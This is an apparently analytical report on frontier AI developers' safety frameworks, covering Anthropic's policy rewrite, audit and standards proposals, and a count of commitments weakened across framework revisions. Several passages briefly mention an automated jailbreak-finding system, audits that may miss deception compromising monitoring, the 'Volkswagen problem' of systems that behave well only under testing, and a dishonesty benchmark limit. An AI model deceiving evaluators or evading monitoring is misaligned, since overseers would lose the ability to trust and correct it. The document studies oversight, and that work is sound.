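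This supports the explanation that Anthropic changed its policy because it had learned from experience. But the main flaw Karnofsky identified was that the policy could force Anthropic to slow down while others carried on. We would also expect that concern if competition drove the change, so the two explanations are hard to separate here. Karnofsky does not think a slowdown would have been good for safety, so he would not accept that commercial pressure explains the change.

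He considered leaving the old conditions in place until Anthropic had to break them, and thought this was not obviously wrong. He decided against it partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow. He also feared that other developers would learn from a last-minute change that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

### The roadmap so far

For each goal in the roadmap, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked who would have to be involved and whether those people thought it was doable. The penalty for missing a goal is now mild: the company will be embarrassed, leadership will be annoyed, and performance reviews will reflect it. Some people at Anthropic doubted that this would motivate staff as strongly as the old threat to stop training models. Karnofsky is fairly optimistic because he believes most of the old policy's force came from everyone knowing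 that leadership had publicly backed a goal, but he says the question is still open.

Some of the record since then is encouraging. By 19 October, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of former roadmap goals, contained five goals, four of which the company counted as completed and one as retired. The company had planned to build, by January 2027, an internal method that found jailbreaks at least as well as the outside researchers it pays to look for them, and it finished in October. In 24 comparisons, its automated system matched the best human attempt once and beat it 23 times, taking a day or two where the humans had weeks or months. A company that wants its classifiers to work would find such a tool useful even without a public goal, so this success is weak evidence of the effect of publicity.

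Other completed goals were easier. One was to write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data, which Anthropic had been highly confident of finishing. It then decided not to set a follow-up goal, reasoning that other internal processes would drive the work. It also postponed part of an experimental security project from May to September because it had moved the resources to a broader effort to fix small weaknesses. That was sensible by Karnofsky's reasoning, since he had worried that Anthropic was neglecting those weaknesses. In October, the company said it had broadly achieved the project's aims but had not focused on the physical security in the original plan.

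The retired goal is the most informative. Anthropic had promised a systematic process, with a target date of 1 October, for checking whether a sample of its training data and rewards agreed with Claude's Constitution. This document describes how the model should behave and is separate from the constitution behind the classifiers. On 19 October, Anthropic reported that the process had found nothing that existing reviews missed, so the company no longer ran it routinely. It also admitted that it had tested its arguments about the model's alignment less extensively than it had intended.

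Engineers have good reason to drop a check that finds nothing new, even though a series of such results gives outsiders evidence that training is going as the company says. As with offline monitoring, the practice lost priority once staff saw little use for it, and the public goal only ensured that Anthropic disclosed this. Public goals seem better at getting people to build something than at getting them to keep up a routine whose main value is reassurance.

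Karnofsky admits that nothing in the new policy's text ensures that a roadmap or a Risk Report will be good. Another company could adopt the same policy and publish something perfunctory. He used to hope that companies would compete over the wording of their policies, and that the wording would then improve their conduct. He now expects that some companies will do good work because they employ people who believe in it, and that others will feel pressure to match the parts that outsiders can see. He says the strength of that pressure depends on how worried people are about AI in general. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one.

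### Objections from readers

Some replies to Karnofsky's essay were appreciative, but many were angry. One critic argued that a company has not committed to pausing under certain conditions if it can change those conditions whenever it likes, and that the condition that mattered in the end was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea. Karnofsky had answered this objection in the essay itself. He said that rewriting the policy had taken about a year of hard work, so the company could hardly revise it whenever it liked. He wants some friction in the process, but less than he encountered.

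A year of internal argument does suggest that the old policy constrained the company somewhat. Smaller revisions are evidently much easier, since Anthropic issued three more versions in the three months after the rewrite. One of them gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and a say in who conducts them, so easy amendment can also improve a policy.

Others objected that people had relied on the old promise when they chose careers or made donations. Karnofsky replied that this was probably partly true, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. He said he would never have agreed that only the details of such a new kind of policy would change, since other projects he had worked on had become almost unrecognisable. This is plausible as a report of his own expectations, but less convincing as an answer to Habryka's account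 of the assurances he got from employees. It is harder to establish how many people made important decisions because of such assurances.

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. One commenter expected him to become extremely rich through her when the company went public, and was astonished that so few people had mentioned this. The essay does not discuss his financial interest, though Karnofsky writes that he wants to balance safety against business costs because he thinks it will reduce risk more, not because he values business goals for their own sake. His financial interest is a reason to be cautious about the claims that only insiders can check, especially the claim that the classifiers would have been worse without the policy, but it does not make his arguments wrong.

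Other critics thought Karnofsky treated politics as something companies could not influence. One argued that frontier developers help to create political will and that Anthropic should be telling the public loudly that a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky had written that "we can't leave this up to the companies", but a reader complained that he had buried the sentence two-thirds of the way through. Anthropic has since moved a little in the critics' direction. It published policy proposals in July, and in October it set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 to either publish proposals on targeting the pace of AI development or explain why it had decided not to.

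### Assessments from outside the company

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund assessed the rewrite for GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became more positive as they studied it. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they noted that the escape clause had made the promise conditional anyway. They saw three options for the company: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and then use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something else, which they preferred. They welcomed the new reporting on internal models and stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protections.

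Even so, they thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks, because disclosing such risks in a Risk Report would not cause the same alarm as breaking a promise to pause. They also objected that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. GovAI suggested some fairly easy commitments that would have helped, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for the roadmap's goals. This seems a good idea on Karnofsky's own terms, because a staffing minimum is achievable and outsiders could check it more easily than whether the company has "broadly achieved" a research goal.

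The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework but urged the company to reverse the change it made in version 3.0. It also judged that the industry's frameworks in general had "weak teeth".

Karnofsky and GovAI both hope that other developers will publish their own Risk Reports and roadmaps. Karnofsky thinks little would be lost if those developers also gave up their promises to pause, because he does not believe any of them would keep such a promise if it required a significant sacrifice. Williams and Freund are more worried that rivals will use Anthropic's example to weaken their commitments without publishing anything in return.

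## The view that evidence lasts only under law or outside inspection

When Anthropic stopped routinely checking its training data against Claude's Constitution, outsiders who found the check reassuring had no way to make the company continue. People who hold the third view expect developers to stop producing most evidence for outsiders unless someone else requires it or collects it, because the developer does the work and other people get most of the benefit.

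Proponents of this view doubt that reputation can substitute for law or outside inspection. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that careful developers bear higher costs, while less careful ones can make similar claims more cheaply. They add that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., give little priority to selling to businesses, so wary customers have little influence over them.

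The same paper contains an exception, Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested consumer products at the manufacturers' expense. Companies choose to pay because buyers avoid products without a trusted certificate. So a law may not be essential, but somebody outside the company must be able to refuse something it wants, such as a sale, an insurance policy or permission to release a model.

### A legal duty to publish

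The mildest proposal would require every large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, as California and New York now do. No company could then gain an advantage by publishing nothing. The developer still writes and pays for the document, and outsiders see only what it chose to write plus any reports the law requires. California can fine a company that breaks the rules, but developers don't need a regulator's approval to release a model. A company can report a serious risk and still comply with the law, as long as the report is truthful and the company has followed its own framework.

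Gallagher finds three gaps in this arrangement. The laws say little about what a framework must contain, no independent party has to verify that the company followed it, and the company can weaken it later. The first gap is common well beyond the United States. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) examined ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The standard requires a business to set objectives such as fairness and to assess its impacts, but leaves all the technical detail to the business.

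### Standards that the company does not write

Gallagher would rather copy financial reporting. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit, writes the accounting rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator, oversees it. A listed company prepares its accounts under those rules and pays an auditor to check them. Investors can therefore compare companies' figures, and a company cannot redefine profit after a bad year. An auditor who finds a serious breach can refuse to approve the accounts, which alarms investors and may bring in the regulator. Similar rules for AI would prevent a developer from narrowing its own definition of a security threat, as Anthropic did in its amended footnote.

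The comparison with accounting is weaker on measurement. Accountants can express most things in money, but there is no agreed unit for the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no generally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. An AI equivalent of an accounting board would have to develop many of the measurement methods as well as the rules.

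Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic want competition to produce those measurements. Under their proposal for regulatory markets, a government sets the required outcome and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one and can switch. The private regulator sets requirements, monitors the developer and can fine it. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that performs badly.

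Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government would announce a date by which developers must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would license only companies whose work gives high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks on a model would not help terrorists make specified toxins. The experts would decide what counts as "high confidence" and revise their judgement as they saw how the licensed companies performed.

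Hadfield and Clark think the government's role matters because deciding how much risk to accept is a political choice. They object to leaving such choices to industry standards bodies, where most technical committee experts work for companies that will adopt the standards. The public may not be able to read the standards either. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards, under a licence that forbade sharing copies.

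Their scheme fits frontier AI less well than it fits banking or self-driving cars. One attraction is that a government could oversee five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but only about a dozen companies have published frontier safety frameworks. Hadfield and Clark admit that very small industries may not support enough competing regulators. With so few customers, a private regulator would also have a strong reason to be lenient. They cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were largely safe from lawsuits over their mistakes.

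### The standards body that companies are planning

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers under the SEC's oversight. He suggested that industry should provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive experts and computing power. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being offered in the United States. The body might also coordinate a slowdown.

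According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured a stronger arrangement in which a federal agency could block a release from its first day, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

By September the plan gave government a smaller role. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it was working with the other two companies on the body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) says an earlier public-private version had stalled. The new body would turn the companies' voluntary promises into specific standards, set rules for reporting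 incidents and decide who is qualified to audit. The companies were still discussing whether it should test models itself.

Without government backing, an industry testing body could embarrass a member whose model failed a test but would struggle to keep that model off the market. Its members could agree on penalties, but they would also fund the body enforcing them. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same weakness.

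Government involvement would not guarantee public evidence, because officials may learn a good deal from vetting models without publishing what they find. In August the White House reviewed its framework for vetting frontier models with several developers. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details.

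### Whether standards would fix the wrong tests

Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks it is too early for legislators to prescribe the content of safety frameworks. According to Gallagher, Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to identify the best standards, so the loose wording of California's law is arguably a strength.

Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard that is an example of what he might fear. It requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The developer needs at least 500 test questions of each kind. Compliance is easy to check, but a model could meet both targets and still be vulnerable to a jailbreak that the test questions don't cover. The developer would have to keep running the test anyway, using staff who might otherwise be designing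 a better one.

Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical standards, but she argues that companies have done badly when they wrote their own, so an expert body should write them under public supervision. Hassabis would have the body he proposes update its tests about every quarter, drop those that no longer distinguish between models, and eventually write secret tests that developers could not train for. Brundage and colleagues would keep an audit's goals stable and let its methods change.

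Ball's own position is closer to this view than his objection suggests. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes competing private bodies that would write technical standards and audit developers, an idea he drew partly from Hadfield and Clark. He is also one of the many listed contributors to AVERI's paper, though this does not mean he endorses all of it. His objection is therefore strong against a test written into a statute but much weaker against a standards body that can revise its tests quickly.

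However, if the tests change every few months, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company's safety work is getting better or worse. Developers will also have frequent chances to argue for easier tests, especially in the early period, when Hassabis would have the body consult them.

### Audits with deep access

Even with a good standard, outsiders can't tell whether a company's report is true. AVERI therefore wants independent auditors to see confidential information, verify what developers say about safety and security, and judge their practices against relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit of its best-known product could miss a riskier model that only employees use.

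In their paper, they define four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust. They describe the costs as loose estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | What auditors can use | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice |
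| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals, decision records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, or sustained concealment |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

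The authors recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible. The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for decoupling. A level 1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements, whereas a level 2 auditor repeats some of its tests, looks for cherry-picked results and asks staff how they really made a release decision. Deliberate deception is harder to catch. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss it as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only while they ran.

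A million-dollar fee is small for a company with billions in revenue, so if leading developers resist level 2 audits, they are probably more worried about exposing secrets or receiving a bad report than about the money.

The company's board would receive the full audit report. The public would get a summary of the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions, and the auditor would confirm that any summary the company published was fair. The company could correct faults before publication, which is good for safety but may make its normal practices look better than they are. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst and report accordingly.

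The auditor could not stop a release, so the effect of a bad report would depend on customers, insurers and governments. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before they buy AI for areas such as health and defence. In an interview for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testing needs measurement standards, mandatory repairs and clear responsibilities to avoid becoming a "checkbox exercise".

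Gallagher's worry that Anthropic's California framework is too easy to pass applies here too. Brundage and colleagues largely concede this, noting that current laws contain few substantive standards to audit against. Their auditors would also use industry best practice and criteria written by experts. That would help, but a company could dismiss an unfavourable verdict as one auditor's opinion unless it had accepted the criteria beforehand. An audit scheme therefore needs something like Gallagher's standards board to do much more than catch false statements.

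### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, which both collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Professional rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Frontier AI has so few developers that a specialist auditor could hardly stay below those limits. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in the AI companies.

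The authors propose barring lead auditors from holding such shares directly, publishing the terms of each audit, and imposing waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers. They also want a government-backed body to inspect the auditors, like the one the United States created for accounting firms after Enron. But they admit that making an auditor's fee independent of its verdict is not enough, because the auditor may still fear losing future work or access.

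A surer remedy would be for someone other than the audited company to pay. Insurers have a financial interest in measuring risk accurately, and regulators could distribute money from a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular scheme because there is little evidence about which works, but they say the audited company should not pay for level 3 audits. AVERI itself has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder. Elon Musk has suggested that developers test one another's models. They would have the expertise and no wish to please the client, but they would gain if a rival were delayed.

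### What this view predicts

If this view is right, a company should keep producing required evidence for longer than voluntary evidence, even in a close race and even when staff no longer find the work useful. If a regulator had required Anthropic's training-data check, it would still be receiving the results. Karnofsky's account predicts instead that staff would follow the wording of such a requirement and forget its purpose, while the competition view predicts that the company would look for the cheapest way to comply.

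This view also predicts that careful and careless developers will produce similar evidence when they face the same rule and the same inspector. Karnofsky, by contrast, expects quality to depend much more on whether a company employs people who believe in the work. The view further predicts that improvements will begin when a duty or an inspection starts and fade when it ends, regardless of what rivals are releasing at the time.

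How much substance safety practices keep should depend on what outsiders can demand. A duty to publish would produce documents that arrive on time but may contain little information. Independent standards would make it harder for a company to narrow its definitions, and audits with deep access would make its documents match its practice more closely. Developers would give their best evidence to whoever has the power to refuse them something they want, so the public might see less even as inspectors see more.

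A developer that kept publishing detailed, unwelcome results for years when nobody could make it do so would count heavily against the view. So would inspection that changed nothing, as seems to have happened with compulsory certification in the chemical industry.

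## Whether safety frameworks weaken when they are revised

Safety frameworks are easier to check than most safety practices, because developers publish each version and anyone can compare them. Few people do, since the documents are long and an important change may be in a footnote. In September 2026 Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute completed a systematic comparison. It covered nearly every public version of the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one since the Seoul summit, along with each company's own account of its revisions. Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere, and companies clearly identified only a little over a third of all the changes. Companies also added many new commitments, so the overall record is mixed.

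### How the study counted changes

Five of the twelve developers had published only one version, so the comparison covers the other seven: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. Zhu traced commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions, counting as a commitment any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, however loosely, from "must" down to "may". For each commitment in the older version, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it in the newer one. Relocated commitments appear only in another document or in a list of non-binding recommendations. Commitments found only in the newer version counted as additions. This produced 710 entries.

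A change was material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses, or what follows from a given result. Rewording that left a commitment equally strong did not count. If a change made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu recorded it as weaker. This rule slightly raises the share of weakenings, which is 75% with the mixed cases and 70% without them.

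The study then classifies each material change by what a reader would learn from the company's account alone. A change counted as announced if the account made clear that the commitment, or a recognisable group containing it, had changed in that direction. It was partly announced if the account pointed to the commitment or group without giving the direction or substance of the change, and silent otherwise. Microsoft, for example, used to hold a discussion every six months on how to improve its framework and now promises one at least every twelve months. This change was partly announced, because the changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions may become less frequent.

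If M is the number of material changes in a revision, P the number partly announced and S the number that were silent, then:

Strict silent revision rate = (S + P) ÷ M

Lenient silent revision rate = S ÷ M

Anthropic made 86 material changes when it replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 58 of 86, or 67%. The lenient rate, which does not, is 27 of 86, or 31%. Anthropic published an explanation of more than 14,000 words, but most of it was about why the company was changing its approach. Readers who wanted to know what had happened to a particular promise usually had to compare the two versions.

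Companies published accounts of eight revisions. These accounts omitted 252 of the 392 material changes (64%) on a strict reading and 118 (30%) on a lenient one. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so they are not included in these figures.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
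| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 (April 2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
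| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions (February 2025 to June 2026) | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

### What companies lost, added and left unsaid

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened them. This share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out, so no single developer explains the result. But the companies also added 173 commitments. Together, added and strengthened commitments come to about 250, slightly more than the number weakened. Meta added 57 commitments in one revision, and without Meta, 219 commitments were weakened and about 180 were added or strengthened. These totals are better evidence of how much companies rewrite their frameworks than of whether the result is safer, because they count a promise to stop training a dangerous model the same as a promise to hold a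 meeting.

Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision shows that safety frameworks don't always weaken when they are revised. Ten of its sixteen changes to existing commitments strengthened them, and it added eleven new ones. This would be surprising if competition steadily weakened frameworks, because the company was close to the front of the race at the time. However, Google DeepMind clearly identified eight of the ten strengthened commitments and none of the six weakened ones.

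That pattern recurs across the study. On the strict reading, which counts vague mentions as silence, 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54) were silent. Weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight revisions with an account. Decoupling would produce this gap. However, the gap almost disappears on the lenient reading, which counts only complete omissions. Companies omitted 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings altogether, and mentioned 37% of weakenings vaguely, compared with 22% of strengthenings. This is milder evidence of decoupling than the strict figures suggest, though a vague mention may be all a company needs to avoid awkward questions.

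Longer accounts were not much more informative. Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, but eight revisions are too few to establish this. A redline (a marked-up copy of the text) helps more. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for the largest, the February 2026 rewrite. When Zhu examined the next revision, the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries alone would have left two of them unclear.

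### How reliable the count is

A Claude model did the first round of coding. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked the rest. Three more runs of the model then gave different results on 249 entries, which Zhu re-examined. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% in the process, because many changes that had looked silent were in fact mentioned vaguely somewhere. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate is more fragile because it depends on how generously a coder reads phrases such as Microsoft's "adjusting".

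Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. They nearly always agreed with Zhu on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction. Their agreement on whether the company had announced the change was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure's inventor requires at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. The models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes. The general finding therefore holds with different coders, but the exact percentages are too uncertain to rely on.

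All the coders followed rules that Zhu had written, and no other human coded anything independently. Anthropic makes the models that coded its policy, but their coding doesn't seem to have been lenient, as they helped classify 56 of the 60 changes to existing commitments in version 3.0 as weakenings, removals or relocations.

The rates also depend on the unit counted. A company that rewrites one section may change six commitments at once and describe them in a single sentence. If we count sections instead of commitments, the strict rate is 49% and the lenient rate 20%. Nobody has calculated the same rate for comparable documents, such as banks' risk policies or the chemical industry's codes, so we can't tell whether 64% is unusually high. Leaving a change out of the changelog is also not evidence of intent to hide it, since the person who wrote the changelog may simply have been more interested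 in the new parts.

### What Anthropic changed in its pause condition

Before the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic had loosened its 2023 promise to pause. In October 2024 it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" and allowed quicker or simpler measures that gave the same assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in the company's account. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

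Version 2.2 still had firm consequences. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a danger threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. If it could not put adequate interim protections in place, it would replace the model with a less capable one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It also promised that if a new model was as capable as one that required the ASL-3 Security Standard, it would pause training until that standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need the strongest measures only rarely.

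None of these clauses appears in version 3.0. Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, all of which depend on competitors.

In the first case, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety. It will match or exceed those competitors' protections, and delay until it can. In the third case, a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic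 could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic makes no promise to delay when competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards, although this is when a race would be most dangerous. Its promise also covers fewer models than the old one did. It applies only to "highly capable" models, meaning those able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. For now, Anthropic tests this by asking whether a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. The ability to help a novice make a biological weapon would not trigger a delay, though Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections for models with that ability.

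The rewrite also reversed the effect of uncertainty. Doubt about a model's abilities led to more protection under version 2.2, but version 3.0 makes a delay depend on clear or strong evidence about other companies. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It will then have to use its judgement, so outsiders will find it hard to show that it should have delayed.

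The old policy's escape clause about reckless rivals was a footnote. Version 3.0 makes the argument behind that clause easier to use but requires more justification for it. If Anthropic decides that industry-wide risk is high but proceeds partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it must publish what it knows about those rivals, explain the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

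Some smaller losses attracted less attention. Version 2.2 listed capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, with cyber operations as the only entry. Anthropic dropped the list without mentioning it in its account of the changes, and version 3.0 has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its weapons thresholds no longer cover radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also removed its promise to notify the US government when a model needs more than baseline protection. It moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, a change its account also leaves out.

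Alongside these losses, the new policy has 26 additions, including the Risk Reports, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, provisions for outside review and coverage of some models that only employees use. Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can now report it to more than one person, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board hears about such reports every quarter. Only nine of the 69 commitments traced from the old policy were kept without material change, so the new policy is closer to a replacement than a revision.

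Some of the coding is debatable. Version 2.2 required a full assessment when a model became notably more capable, which could mean a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements. Version 3.0 requires a Risk Report every three to six months and a published discussion whenever Anthropic deploys a significantly more capable model. Zhu coded this as a weakening because the numerical trigger disappeared. But a report due whether or not anything has changed is in some ways harder to avoid than an assessment that depends on Anthropic's own estimate of effective compute.

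### Lost numbers and softer promises at other developers

Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Until September 2025, a model reached it if it could accelerate AI progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020–2024. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0. That version compares progress with "historical rates" and gives no number. The earlier figure was only an example, but it gave outsiders a rough idea of what to look for. Without a number or a specified baseline, two people could easily disagree about what counts as substantial acceleration. The new wording also covers only a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI progress, while the old wording included any model that could be.

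*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes other changes in the same revision. Google DeepMind had said it would update its safety cases through red-teaming and new threat models, but now said it might update them if monitoring after release made this necessary. It also merged two cyber thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one that had none.

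The timing of a change at xAI is more suspicious. A draft framework from February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. The draft had never been official policy, and xAI gave no explanation, so this doesn't prove that the company removed the thresholds because its model had passed them. But we would expect this sequence if companies dropped commitments that became difficult to keep. In the same revision, xAI replaced a commitment to let external red teams test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications.

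xAI later dropped another number, the limit on lying that critics had used against its coding model. In the framework of December 2025, a model had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. By June 2026 the company had replaced this lax limit with a general procedure for deciding whether each risk was acceptable.

OpenAI weakened its commitment to outside access when it revised its Preparedness Framework. In the first version, published in December 2023, it said it would "continue to enable external research and government access" to deepen its testing. The April 2025 version leaves third-party evaluation to the company's discretion, and OpenAI did not mention this change in any of the changelog's twelve items. It did list another concession there, that it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones.

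OpenAI seems to have continued outside testing despite its weaker clause. In the summer of 2026, a panel of experts rated it first among nine companies for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a range of external testers. A company can therefore maintain a strong practice after weakening its written commitment. But outsiders have lost some assurance that the testing will continue, because OpenAI could stop it without breaking a firm promise.

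Meta changed its rule for models at its "High" risk level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and said so in its changelog. The change is smaller than the labels suggest, because the new rule still forbids external release unless strong evidence shows that the protections reduce the risk to a moderate level. Meta made an earlier change less visibly. In March 2025 it replaced the version 1.1 file without changing the version number, so someone who had already downloaded the file would have had no reason to download it again. The new file deleted a few words from the statement of scope, so the framework still covered models that exceeded the most capable existing ones but no longer covered models that only matched them.

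### How outside graders judged the frameworks

A framework can weaken and still be better than its competitors, so outside assessments of the whole documents offer a useful comparison. Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk is acceptable, reduces it and organises decisions. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving lower marks for phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored most criteria first, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results.

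Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The benchmark was deliberately ambitious, but every developer could have scored higher with known methods, since a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap was widest in governance, where most developers lacked things that banks have had for years, such as a senior risk officer and internal audits.

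The study assessed what companies promised rather than what they did, and a company could score well by describing a badly designed process. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Their 34% score for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of its framework, not necessarily to version 3.0. Version 2.2 earned full marks for using both time and computing power to define how often Anthropic would test models, and 90% for sharing information with governments and other companies. Version 3.0 lacks the computing trigger and the promise to notify the government, which supported those marks, but its new provisions for outside review might earn points elsewhere.

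The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its summer edition used 37 indicators in six areas, with evidence up to 3 June. The institute compiled material on nine companies from public sources and a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best against absolute standards and chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

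| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
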